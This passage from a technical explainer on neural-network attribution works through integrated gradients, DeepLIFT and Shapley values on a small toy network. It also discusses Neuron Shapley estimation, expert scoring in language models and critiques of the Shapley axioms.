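On the straight path in the five-unit network, this gives a and b 0.25 each, c and d 1.5 each, and e 1. The scores add up to 4.5 instead of 5. They also depend on each unit's scale, as the raw gradient does.

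Internal influence can also have the wrong sign as a measure of how much a unit added to the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a unit that computes y = −x and passes y straight to the output. When x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The slope of the output with respect to y is +1 throughout, so the unit's influence is +1, which correctly indicates that raising y would raise the output. Its conductance is that slope times the change in y, or +1 × (−1) = −1, which matches the change in the output.

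DeepLIFT avoids the series of steps by running the network only on the reference and the actual input, and recording how much each neuron's input and output changed between the two. Its Rescale rule then replaces each ReLU's slope with the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input. A backward pass multiplies these ratios along each route, as it would ordinary slopes.

For a and b, the input and output of relu(a + b) both rise from 0 to 4, a ratio of 1. The input to relu(a + b − 1) rises from −1 to 3 and its output from 0 to 3, a ratio of 0.75. These neurons enter F with weights 1 and −1, so the combined ratio is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. This gives a a score of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 and b a score of 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. The rule gives all five units the same scores as integrated gradients.

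DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree exactly here because only one layer of ReLUs lies between the units and the output. The input to each ReLU changes at a constant rate along the straight path, so each ReLU's average slope equals the ratio that DeepLIFT uses. With more layers, the inputs to later ReLUs don't change at a constant rate. Sarpong and Commey list attention and skip connections among the parts that break the equivalence, so DeepLIFT is not a safe substitute for integrated gradients in transformers.

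DeepLIFT is complete and fast. In the experiment by Shrikumar and colleagues, it took about 15 seconds, compared with 564 seconds for conductance at ten steps, though they note that better batching would have made conductance faster. However, DeepLIFT's scores depend on how the network is built. Two networks that compute the same function of the units can get different scores, which cannot happen with integrated gradients along the same path. A second rule, RevealCancel, is meant to deal with opposing effects that Rescale and integrated gradients both handle poorly, but it makes the method more complicated.

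### The same total, divided differently

The proof of completeness works for any reasonably smooth path, because the integral of dF/dα depends only on the path's endpoints. But each unit's score depends on the path taken. For example, if we restore the units of the five-unit network one at a time, each unit's score is the change in the target while we restore that unit.

| Path from zero to the actual activations | a | b | c | d | e | Sum |
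|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 5 |
| One at a time: a, b, c, d, e | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| One at a time: e, d, c, b, a | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Sarpong and Commey conclude that two paths with the same endpoints are two ways of dividing the same credit, and that neither is necessarily wrong. Without further assumptions, the network does not determine which division is right. Some methods deliberately change the path. Guided integrated gradients uses the gradients to choose the path, to reduce noise, and Blur integrated gradients starts from a blurred picture and gradually sharpens it.

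Symmetry is the usual argument for the straight path, but it doesn't rule out all other paths. It requires two units to get equal scores if exchanging them never changes the target and they have equal activations and equal reference values. The straight path treats c and d equally, unlike the two step-by-step paths. But Lundstrom and colleagues cite a 2021 result that other single paths also meet all the original requirements and are easy to construct. Symmetry also doesn't justify giving a three times as much as b. Either unit is enough to bring the first term to 1, and a gets more only because its activation is three times as large and so rises three times as fast.

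Apollo Research's forum post *Interpretability* gives a different defence, based on a change of basis. A layer's activations form a vector, which we can describe with any set of perpendicular axes, not only the set that gives each neuron its own axis. If one of the new axes points along the activation vector (measured from the reference), the vector has a single nonzero coordinate. The post requires this coordinate to receive all the credit, because the others are zero.

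For a and b, the activation vector is (3, 1). One new axis points along this vector, and the other is perpendicular to it, along (−1, 3). On the straight path, the perpendicular coordinate is always 0, so the first axis gets the full score of 1 and the perpendicular axis gets 0. If a moves first and b second, the path leaves the line. While a rises from 0 to 1, the perpendicular coordinate becomes negative. The perpendicular axis then gets a score of −0.2 and the first axis gets 1.2, even though the perpendicular coordinate is 0 at both ends of the path. Any other path that leaves the straight line causes the same problem for some target.

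The argument has a gap because its proof sketch starts from a 2004 theorem by Friedman about sharing costs, which says that only averages over monotone paths meet a few basic requirements. That theorem assumes that costs never fall when someone demands more, and that nobody's share is negative. Lundstrom and colleagues show that it does not carry over to neural networks, whose targets can fall and whose scores can be negative. They repair it by also requiring that no unit get a negative score if moving units towards their actual activations can never lower the target. (The conductance of −1 for unit t violates this.) The post's argument needs this requirement too. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later gave four other sets of requirements that each single out integrated gradients within a class of methods, so the method's uniqueness doesn't depend on the post's proof.

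Apollo Research argues that the scores should behave well under a change of axes because hidden layers have no obviously preferred axes. This is plausible for the residual stream but not for ReLU neurons, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately and would compute something else along rotated axes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* offers some evidence that this matters. When integrated gradients selected the units, circuits made of neurons inside MLP blocks were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the blocks' outputs. The paper's proposed explanation is that the activation function gives the neurons preferred axes, which the outputs lack. The change-of-basis argument is therefore a good reason to use the straight path for directions in the residual stream, but a weaker one for neurons.

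A commenter on the post doubted that the slope near the reference should count at all. In the five-unit network, a and b get all their credit from the first quarter of the path, where every activation is below a quarter of its actual value. If these units are always fully on or off, all of those states are off-distribution. The same commenter saw no need for completeness, but someone replied that it keeps the scores properly normalised.

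Averaging along a path also leaves the choice of reference open. With the mean activations from the earlier example (1.5 for a and 0.5 for each other unit), the first and third terms are already at their ceilings when the path starts. The scores are 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 0, so unit e again gets 0. They correctly add up to 3, the difference between F = 5 and F = 2 at the means.

Apollo Research describe another problem with using means when scoring several layers. The mean of a later layer is usually not the value that layer takes when the earlier layer is at its mean. For example, if e is on for half of all inputs, min(2e, 1) has a mean of 0.5, but its value at e's mean is 1. As a result, credit that adds up relative to one layer's means doesn't add up relative to the next layer's. They say they don't yet have a principled way to choose the reference.

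## How is a Shapley value computed for a unit?

When we restored the five units one at a time, their scores depended on the order. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging each unit's score over all possible orders.

Let v(S) be the target when the units in coalition S are intact and all the others are at their reference values. For a given order, let P be the set of units that we restore before unit i. Restoring i then changes the target by v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P), which is the unit's marginal contribution in that order. The Shapley value is the average of this number over all n! orders:

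φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)], summed over all orders.

Five units have 120 orders, but many of these repeat the same comparison, because v(P) doesn't depend on the order within P. If S is a coalition of s units without i, its members can come before i in s! different orders, and the remaining n − s − 1 units can follow i in (n − s − 1)! orders. Grouping the orders this way turns the average into a sum over coalitions:

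φᵢ = Σ [s!·(n − s − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S without i.

With five units, the weight is 1/5 for the empty coalition, 1/20 for each of the four coalitions of one unit, and 1/30 for each of the six coalitions of two. The weights for each size add up to 1/5, so we can average the marginal contributions within each size and then average the five results.

| Units already intact | Coalitions | Average contribution of a | Average contribution of c | Average contribution of e |
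|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Shapley value | | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Restoring a adds 1 point only if b is still missing, and restoring c adds 3 points only if d is already intact. The same is true with a and b swapped, or c and d swapped, so a and b each score 0.5 and c and d each score 1.5. The fifth unit scores 1, which brings the total to 5.

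This network allows a shortcut, because what a adds depends only on whether b comes earlier, which happens in half of the orders. The Shapley value of a is therefore the mean of what a adds when restored alone and what the network loses when only a is missing, or (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The same calculation gives (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 for c and (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for e. Removal effects count a pair's whole interaction in both units' scores, and restoring units alone counts it in neither. The Shapley value gives half to each unit, so the total is 5, compared with 7 for removal and 3 for restoring units alone.

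The shortcut can fail when three or more units interact. The earlier example, min(relu(x + y + z − 1), 1), outputs 1 when at least two of the three units are present, and each unit scored 0 on both removal and restoration. But restoring the second unit always raises the output from 0 to 1, and each unit comes second in a third of the orders. Each unit's Shapley value is therefore 1/3, so Shapley values can detect units that both simpler tests miss.

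### Four axioms and one formula

The usual argument for this average is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency (another name for completeness): the scores add up to the target minus its value with all units ablated.
- Symmetry: two units get equal scores if adding either one to any coalition without them has the same effect.
- Null player: a unit gets 0 if adding it to a coalition never changes the target.
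- Additivity: if the target is the sum of two other targets, each unit's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

Efficiency holds because the marginal contributions in any order add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and the fully ablated one. Ghorbani and Zou write that the scores add up to the performance of the full network, which is true only if the fully ablated network scores zero. That is nearly the case for Inception-v3, which chooses among 1,000 classes. The other network they studied is a SqueezeNet that classifies faces by gender with 98.0% accuracy. About 60% of its test faces belong to one gender, so a fully ablated network that gives the same answer for every face is right about 40% or 60% of the time, and the filters' scores add up to only the difference between that and 98.0%.

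Additivity lets researchers combine Shapley values computed on separate datasets. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of hospitals that use the same model but cannot share patients' records. Each hospital can compute the units' values on its own data, and a weighted sum of these gives the values for all the patients.

Their proof that no other rule satisfies all four axioms adapts Shapley's original one. It starts from a very simple value function, which is 1 if every unit in some group R is intact and 0 otherwise. Units outside R are null players and get 0. Units inside R are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and efficiency makes each share 1 divided by the size of R. Any value function is a weighted sum of these simple ones, with the weight of group R given by

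w(R) = Σ (−1)^(|R| − |T|) · v(T), summed over all groups T within R,

where |R| is the number of units in R. Additivity then fixes every unit's score.

In the five-unit network, the groups with nonzero weights are {a}, {b} and {e} with weight 1 each, {a, b} with weight −1, and {c, d} with weight 3. Unit a gets 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, c gets 3/2 = 1.5, and e gets 1, as before.

Removal effects satisfy every axiom except efficiency. Integrated gradients satisfies efficiency, but it gave a 0.75 and b 0.25, which violates symmetry as defined here. Adding a to any coalition has the same effect as adding b, because either one is enough to bring the first term to 1. The value function depends only on the output when units are fully on or fully off, so it is not affected by a's activation being three times as large as b's. Integrated gradients also uses the states in between. If a's activation were 300 instead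 of 3, integrated gradients would give it more than 0.99 of the point, while its Shapley value would still be 0.5.

The size of an activation does matter if it changes the target for some coalition. If unit a's activation were 0.4, a alone could bring the first term only to 0.4. Its Shapley value would be (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2, and b's would be (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8.

The Shapley value and integrated gradients also agree on a and b if we divide the network differently. Suppose we replace a with three units that each have an activation of 1. These and b are four interchangeable units, each with a Shapley value of 0.25. The three parts of a get 0.75 in total and b gets 0.25, as with integrated gradients. The Shapley value treats whatever we call a unit as one player, however large its activation.

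### Estimating the value from random orders

For larger networks, researchers sample orders at random. For each order, they restore the units one at a time and record each unit's marginal contribution. They then average each unit's contributions over the sampled orders. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average however many orders they sample.

For unit c, each order gives a contribution of 0 or 3 with equal chance, so the standard deviation of a single draw is 1.5. The standard error of an average over m orders is 1.5/√m, or 0.15 for 100 orders, and about 95% of estimates from 100 orders lie between 1.2 and 1.8. Reducing the standard error to 0.015 would take 10,000 orders. Unit a's draws are 0 or 1, equally likely, so its standard error after 100 orders is 0.05. Unit e always contributes 1, so a single order gives its exact value. Units whose contributions depend heavily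 on which other units are intact need the most samples.

Checking efficiency does not reveal these errors, because the contributions add up to 5 in every order, and so the estimated scores add up to 5 even after one order. When c's draw is 3, d's is 0, so any excess in c's score is matched by a shortfall in d's. After 100 orders, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 0.3, which can make two identical units look clearly different.

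Pairing each order with its reverse can reduce the error. In the five-unit network, one such pair is enough for exact scores, because c comes before d in one order and after d in the other. A pair may not give exact scores when three or more units interact. If the output needs any two of three units, the middle unit gets all the credit in both an order and its reverse.

Each order takes about as many runs as there are units. The same coalition can occur in several orders, so a researcher who stores the results needs fewer new runs as sampling continues (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016, *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*). The five-unit network never needs more than 32 runs. With thousands of units, repeats are rare except among very small and very large coalitions.

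### The Neuron Shapley algorithm

Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm estimates the scores of all the filters in an image classifier as follows.

1. Draw a random order of the filters and start from the intact network.
2. Ablate the filters one after another in that order, fixing each filter's output at its mean over a set of validation images.
3. After each ablation, measure the performance again and record the fall as that filter's marginal contribution.
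4. Once performance drops below a threshold, stop running the network and record 0 for all the remaining filters.
5. Update each filter's average and the confidence interval around it.
6. Draw another order, but sample only the filters that might still belong on either side of the cut-off for the top 100. Stop when there are none left.

Removing units one at a time from the intact network gives the same estimates as restoring them one at a time to the ablated one, because the reverse of a random order is also a random order. The threshold in step 4, called early truncation, and the selective sampling in step 6 make the algorithm fast.

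Early truncation works because large networks fail after losing a small share of their filters. Ablating about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random ruins its accuracy, as does ablating about 20% of SqueezeNet's. The algorithm can therefore skip more than 90% of the runs in each order for Inception-v3. Ghorbani and Zou give that network's truncation threshold as 20% accuracy in one appendix and 10% in another.

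The skipped contributions are not always zero, so truncation biases the scores. Suppose the threshold is 2.5 in the five-unit network. Removing c or d lowers F to 2 or less, so every unit removed afterwards gets 0. Unit e then gets its point only if it is removed before both c and d, which happens in a third of the orders, so its score falls from 1 to 0.33. The scores of a and b fall from 0.5 to 0.08 each, while c and d keep their 1.5. This threshold is unrealistically high, but the bias has the same direction at realistic ones. Truncation leaves out contributions that units make only in badly damaged networks, and the scores no longer add up to the full total.

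The selective sampling comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines without wasting coins on the bad ones. For a filter with t samples, the confidence interval extends on each side of the average by

√(2·ln(2/δ)·V/t) + 7R·ln(2/δ)/(3(t − 1)),

where V is the variance of its samples, R is the range of possible contributions, and δ is the allowed probability of error. The first term shrinks quickly for filters whose contributions hardly vary. If a filter's interval doesn't contain the 100th-largest score, allowing for a small tolerance, the filter clearly belongs inside or outside the top 100 and needs no more samples.

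This interval is conservative. For unit c after 100 orders, with δ = 0.05, it extends 0.67 on each side, while the usual approximation of two standard errors extends 0.30. Ghorbani and Zou set R to 1, which allows for one filter accounting for the network's entire accuracy. With that R and their tolerance of 0.0001, the second term alone requires about 86,000 samples, even for a filter whose contribution never varies.

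This explains much of the difference they measured on SqueezeNet. Sampling every filter until its interval was narrow enough took about 100,000 samples per filter. The bandit version needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters, and 8.7% as many on average. It lost little accuracy, as the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.988. Filters close to the cut-off still needed many samples.

The paper describes a run on Inception-v3 that sampled 3,000 orders and took 21 hours on 100 machines. By the paper's formula, 3,000 samples leave an uncertainty of at least ±0.2 percentage points, while an average filter's share of the accuracy is about 0.004 points. The run is therefore precise enough to identify filters with exceptionally large scores, but not to establish exactly which filters make up the top 100.

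The filters with the highest scores are important to the network's accuracy. Ablating the top 10 lowered Inception-v3's test accuracy from 74% to 38%, and ablating the top 20 lowered it to 8%, whereas ablating 20 random filters had no effect. Ghorbani and Zou report that they had to ablate twice as many filters to reduce accuracy to chance when they ranked the filters by conductance.

Scores can also be negative. When the target was SqueezeNet's accuracy on a set of faces balanced by gender and skin colour, some filters lowered that accuracy on average. Ablating the filters with the most negative scores raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy on this set from 84.9% to 91.7%, without retraining.

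### From brain lesions to digit classifiers

This approach grew out of dissatisfaction with single lesions. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, concluded that even simple neuronal systems must be studied with several lesions at once. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which computes the Shapley value of each part of a system from the effects of combined lesions. They applied it to a model of the circuit that controls a lamprey's swimming, and to experiments that temporarily switched off parts of cats' brains by cooling them. In 2006, *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* applied the Shapley value to the networks that control evolved artificial agents.

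In living systems, experimenters cannot measure most coalitions. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* examines how the worm *C. elegans* moves towards attractive chemicals. It used measurements for 31 of the 256 coalitions of eight pairs of sensory neurons, and a regression model to predict the rest. One pair, ASH, got a negative score, which fits other evidence that it helps the worm avoid toxic chemicals. Zavaglia and colleagues also had to predict missing combinations in their study of stroke patients. The patients provided 77 patterns of damage for the left hemisphere and 72 for the right, but the eight regions in each hemisphere have 256 possible combinations. In an artificial network, the experimenter can run any coalition, which removes the error that comes from predicting them. Fakhar and Hilgetag ran coalitions directly in their study of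 the arcade-game network.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, used the method to study how training affects the division of labour among neurons. Their networks classified handwritten digits with one hidden layer of 5 to 200 neurons. They trained some without regularisation and others with a penalty on either the sum of the weights' absolute values (L1) or the sum of their squares (L2). They repeated each setting ten times, estimated each neuron's Shapley value for accuracy with zero as the reference, and then ablated groups of neurons in the 200-neuron networks.

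| Training | After ablating the 40 highest-scoring neurons | After ablating the 160 lowest-scoring neurons |
|---|---|---|
| L1 or L2 penalty | Accuracy falls to chance, with a stronger effect for L1 | No change |
| No penalty | Accuracy falls to 50% | Slight fall |

Both penalties therefore concentrated the contributions to accuracy in a minority of neurons, some of which contributed on many digits. Without a penalty, the contributions were spread across more neurons, and some neurons raised accuracy on certain digits while lowering it on others. The experiment compares the top of the ranking with the bottom, so it doesn't show whether removing each neuron on its own would have identified the same 40.

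To measure the spread, Dixit and colleagues square each neuron's score and divide by the sum of the squares to get proportions pᵢ. Their index is the entropy of these proportions divided by its maximum:

D = −Σ pᵢ·log pᵢ / log n.

D is 1 if all scores have the same size and 0 if one neuron has all the credit. For the five-unit network, the squared scores are 0.25, 0.25, 2.25, 2.25 and 1, which gives D = 0.81. In the digit classifiers, D fell as the networks grew, and fell much further with a penalty than without one. Among the digits, 9 had the highest D and 1 the lowest, so recognising the more complicated shape involved more neurons. The networks also used similar sets of neurons for digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9.

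Dropout seems to change how much each filter contributes to a network's performance. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with a dropout rate of one half, and its filters' scores were closer to zero. Ablating almost half of the filters, starting with the lowest-scoring, did little harm to its performance, but ablating the 30 highest-scoring filters still ruined it.

Dixit and colleagues tested the assumption, common among people who shrink networks, that neurons with large weights matter most. They compared each neuron's Shapley value with the average absolute size of its incoming and outgoing weights. The correlation was close to zero in unregularised networks with up to about 50 neurons, roughly the number the task required. It rose in larger networks, and was high at every size with a regularisation penalty, especially L1.

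They suggest, but did not test, that every neuron is needed in a network of minimal size, so the size of its weights indicates little about its importance, whereas in larger networks a few neurons can dominate and develop larger weights. Scale may also matter, because rescaling a ReLU neuron, as in the earlier example of c's gradient, changes the average size of its weights but not its Shapley value. Unregularised training does not prevent such imbalances, but a regularisation penalty discourages them. Weight size is therefore a more reasonable substitute for the Shapley value in regularised networks than in unregularised ones.

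Researchers still use these scores to decide which neurons to keep. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) applies them to networks that learn several tasks one after another. The paper contrasts the scores' continuous ranking with earlier methods that only mark each neuron as important or unimportant.

### Active units and contributing units

A unit's activation is also a poor guide to its Shapley value. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) showed this for signals that change over time in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*. They attributed the output signal to the units, so each unit had a separate Shapley value at each time step, and the values at each step added up to the output at that step.

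In the first experiment, 30 sine waves fed a single artificial neuron. When the neuron just added the waves, each wave's contribution was the wave itself. When it also doubled the sum, the contributions doubled. When it passed the sum through tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1, the contributions no longer had the shape of the waves.

The same input contributes less when other inputs have already pushed the function close to its ceiling. Suppose the output is the tanh of the sum of two inputs. If the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the first contributes tanh(1) = 0.76. If both are 1, the output is tanh(2) = 0.96 and each input contributes half of it, 0.48. If the second input rises to 2, the first contributes only 0.40.

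Fakhar and colleagues then trained an echo state network to continue a chaotic signal. Its 36 hidden neurons feed one another through fixed random connections, and training adjusts only the weights that combine their activations into the output. One neuron looked almost inactive, with an activation that stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, but it made a large contribution to the output. Across neurons, the correlation between activation and contribution ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

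The output weights explain part of the mismatch. The neuron with the largest weight had a small range of activity but a widely varying contribution, and the neuron with the smallest weight showed the opposite. But multiplying a neuron's activation by its output weight would give only its direct effect. Ablating a neuron also changes the signals that other neurons receive, and the Shapley value includes the effects of those changes.

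This result is harder to interpret because Fakhar and colleagues retrained the output weights after each ablation to keep the network stable. Their scores therefore partly measure how well the remaining neurons could take over after retraining. They report that retraining did not affect the pattern, because 50 repetitions with different random seeds gave the same result. Those repetitions don't test the effect of retraining, but they also provide an analysis without it. The sine-wave examples involve no retraining and are enough to show that activity and contribution can differ.

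### Players from several layers

Ghorbani and Zou treated the filters of all layers as players in one game, so that the scores would include interactions between layers. In this game, an intact unit in a later layer still computes its usual function, but its activation changes when units in earlier layers are ablated.

The choice of which units to score together also changes the scores. The five-unit network has five neurons in its next layer, and we can score each layer separately or all ten units together, again with zero as the reference.

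| Unit | Scored with its own layer | Scored with both layers |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| c | 1.5 | 1 |
| d | 1.5 | 1 |
| e | 1 | 0.5 |
| relu(a + b) | 4 | 2 |
| relu(a + b − 1) | −3 | −1.33 |
| relu(c + d − 1) | 3 | 1 |
| relu(2e) | 2 | 1 |
| relu(2e − 1) | −1 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 5 for each layer | 5 in total |

When we score the layers separately, each layer receives all 5 points, but in the joint game the two layers share them. The second term of F requires c, d and relu(c + d − 1), so each of the three gets 1 of its 3 points. If we inserted another neuron that copied relu(c + d − 1), these shares would fall to 0.75, even though c and d would affect the output as before. A low score in a joint game can therefore mean that the unit is part of a long chain of units that are all necessary.

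The score of 2 for relu(a + b) exceeds the 1 point that the whole first term contributes. The intact network subtracts relu(a + b − 1) from relu(a + b), but half of all coalitions leave out the subtracted neuron, and the first term can then rise to 4. The joint game gives weight to these states even though they are off-distribution, because the two neurons normally work together.

A joint game can also credit a backup unit in a later layer. In the earlier network with output u + v and v = relu(1 − u), either unit alone brings the output to 1, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. The backup, v, gets this value even though its activation is 0 in the intact network.

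Dixit and colleagues applied a joint game to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight alternative blocks, called experts, and uses two of them for each token. They scored all 256 experts on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. Sampling 1,000 orders took just under nine days on one graphics processor. One expert in the first layer stood out on every kind of task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, whereas removing the other seven experts in its layer made no significant difference.

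Dixit and colleagues also removed experts in order of their arithmetic scores and tested the model on school maths problems, of which it originally solved about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by 14%, and removing a single high-scoring one lowered it by a similar amount. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. The extremes of the ranking therefore held on problems that the team had not used to compute the scores.

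The middle of such a ranking is less certain. If 256 experts shared 87.8 points of accuracy equally, each would get about 0.34 points. If an expert's contribution had a standard deviation of 5 points across orders, its average over 1,000 orders would have a standard error of 0.16 points, almost half of that equal share.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* reduces the computation by approximating Shapley values from pairs of units. The 2026 paper scored all 704 attention heads in the 22 layers of TinyLlama, a small language model, on 500 maths problems, and found most of the influential heads in layers 8 to 16. An approximation that includes only individual effects and pairwise interactions can miss larger redundant groups. For three interchangeable units, as in min(x + y + z, 1), such an approximation gives each unit a score of 0 instead of 1/3, because restoring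 any one of them alone adds 1 point and its interactions with the other two subtract half a point each.

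## What do the axioms behind these scores fail to guarantee?

Suppose the first term of the five-unit network had a weight of 3, like the second, making the target 3·min(a + b, 1) + 3·relu(c + d − 1) + min(2e, 1). Units a, b, c and d would then all have a Shapley value of 1.5, even though a and b can replace each other and c and d work only together. The equal scores don't show that deleting a alone would leave the target unchanged, while deleting c alone would lower it by 3.

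Averaging removes the difference, because a adds 3 points in the half of the orders where b is missing, and c adds 3 points in the half where d is intact. No other result satisfies the axioms, because additivity lets us score each term separately and symmetry splits each term's 3 points equally.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme case. The output being explained is the product of d independent inputs that each average zero, and the value function averages over the missing inputs. Any coalition that lacks an input is then worth 0, so each input gets 1/d of the output, even if one is a hundred times larger than the others.

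They trace part of the problem to additivity, the least intuitive of the axioms. Without it, a rule could divide the total equally among all units that are not null players. This rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, and in the weighted network it would give each of the five units 7/5 = 1.4. Additivity is therefore needed to single out the Shapley value. It is clearly useful for some targets, though. If the target is the difference between two logits, additivity ensures that a unit's score is its score for the first logit minus its score for the second.

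### Scoring pairs as well as units

Interaction indices are the usual reply. The pairwise interaction from the earlier discussion of joint removal is −3 for a and b and +3 for c and d, which separates the two pairs immediately. But it covers only the removal of two units from an otherwise intact network. The Shapley interaction index averages the same quantity over every coalition S of the other units:

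Iᵢⱼ = Σ [s!·(n − s − 2)!/(n − 1)!] · [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)].

The index helps when three units are interchangeable, as in min(x + y + z, 1). The simple interaction between x and y is 0 because it is measured with z present. The index averages this with the interaction when z is missing, which is −1, and the result of −0.5 reveals the redundancy.

But an average over coalitions can also hide how two units interact. If the output requires any two of the three units x, y and z, then x and y are both necessary when z is missing, and their interaction is +1. When z is intact, either x or y is enough, and their interaction is −1. The interaction index averages these to 0, the same value it gives two units that never interact.

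The pair scores also can't be added to the Shapley values to get the total, because the Shapley values already include a share of every interaction. In 2019, Agarwal, Dhamdhere and Sundararajan proposed an index whose scores do add up to the total. Its version for pairs gives each unit only what it adds when restored alone and assigns the rest to pairs. In the weighted network, a and b get 3 each, e gets 1, c and d get 0, the pair of a and b gets −3, and the pair of c and d gets 3, which add up to 7.

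Scoring pairs of units takes more runs and produces more scores to read. Each pair needs four runs for every coalition sampled, although pairs can share some of them. The filters of Inception-v3 form 148 million pairs and about 850 billion triples. A complete account would need the weight w(R), from the proof that the Shapley value is unique, for every group of units. A network with n units has 2ⁿ − 1 such weights, and *Matryoshka attribution* likewise states that a complete causal account of n components takes 2ⁿ forward passes.

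Testing each unit by both removal and restoration, as before, takes less computation but is only a partial remedy. It distinguishes a from c but doesn't show which units are partners.

### The axioms do not choose the value function

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) points out that computing a Shapley value requires first defining the value function v(S). The axioms constrain how to divide v, but not how to define it. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) conclude that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless in practice, because researchers have used the same theorem to justify many different scores built on different value functions.

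Three versions are common. They come from work on inputs, but they carry over to units.

| Version | Value of a coalition S |
|---|---|
| Single reference | The target with S at its actual activations and the other units at one fixed reference |
| Interventional | The same, averaged over references taken from other inputs |
| Conditional | The average target over those inputs on which the units in S have their present activations |

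Zero and mean ablation use the first version, and resampling uses the second. Sarpong and Commey note that the interventional and conditional versions agree only if the features are independent.

Units in a trained layer are rarely independent. Suppose again that c and d are always both on or both off, each on half of all inputs, and that training had produced the term 3d instead of 3·relu(c + d − 1). The network then doesn't use c. When both units are on, the term is 3, which is 1.5 above its average over inputs, so there are 1.5 points to divide. The interventional version gives all of them to d. In the conditional version, v({c}) = v({d}) = 3 because every input with either unit on has both on, so each unit gets 0.75. The conditional version gives the same scores for 3·relu(c + d − 1), because the two formulas agree on every state it uses.

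Researchers disagree about whether credit for an unused feature is a mistake. Kumar and colleagues cite some researchers who welcome it because it can expose a proxy, as when a lender's model penalises a neighbourhood instead of the race of its residents. Others call it paradoxical, and Sundararajan and Najmi agree. In their example, the function is y², the input to explain is x = 5 and y = 5, and almost all other inputs have x = 1 and y = 1 or 2. The conditional Shapley value gives x and y 11.25 each, although the function doesn't contain x.

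They also claim that the conditional version violates additivity, but their example depends on changing the players between games. They score y² with y as the only player, x with x as the only player, and the sum with both. If both variables take part in all three games, y gets 11.25 for y² and 2 for x, which add up to the 13.25 it gets for the sum.

Sundararajan and Najmi's point about sparse data is more serious for hidden units. If no other example shares the exact value of any feature, one feature is enough to identify the example. The feature added first then gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives every feature an equal share, whatever the function is. A neuron's positive activations almost never repeat exactly, so the conditional version would tend to give all the active neurons in a layer similar scores. Treating nearby values as equal avoids this, but Sundararajan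 and Najmi found that the scores then changed with the definition of "nearby". In a model that predicted the progression of diabetes, the conditional version gave nonzero scores to seven of ten features that the model didn't use, while the single-reference version gave them 0.

They therefore recommend the single-reference version and prove that it is the only method that satisfies a version of the Shapley axioms stated for the function itself, is unaffected by a change of units, and satisfies demand monotonicity. Demand monotonicity requires that if the function never falls as a feature rises, the feature's score never falls as its value rises. Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies the same list with proportionality in place of demand monotonicity. Proportionality requires scores to be proportional to the features' values when the function depends only on their sum and the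 reference is zero. This is why a's score from integrated gradients was three times b's.

The target min(p, q) shows the cost of giving up demand monotonicity. With p = 1, q = 2 and a reference of zero, integrated gradients gives p the full score of 1. If p rises to 3, the minimum becomes 2, and q gets all of it. Raising p has lowered its score from 1 to 0, although raising p can never lower the target. The Shapley value goes from 0.5 to 1. (For p = 5 and q = 1, Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but their definition gives 0.5 each.)

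They also show that applying the Shapley value one layer at a time and passing the credit backwards, as Deep SHAP does, breaks the guarantees. Suppose the output is x₁x₂x₃, where each input is 1 and its reference value is 0. If the network computes x₁x₂ first, x₃ gets half of the credit and the other two get a quarter each, but if it computes x₂x₃ first, x₁ gets half. Applying the Shapley value to all three inputs in a single game gives each a third.

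### Coalitions the network never reaches

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two averaged versions, conditional and interventional, a catch-22. The conditional version requires a model of how the features depend on one another, while the interventional one runs the network on impossible combinations of feature values. If a model's third input is always the product of the first two, replacing only the third creates an input that training never covered. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved fairly on the artificial ones used to compute the scores.

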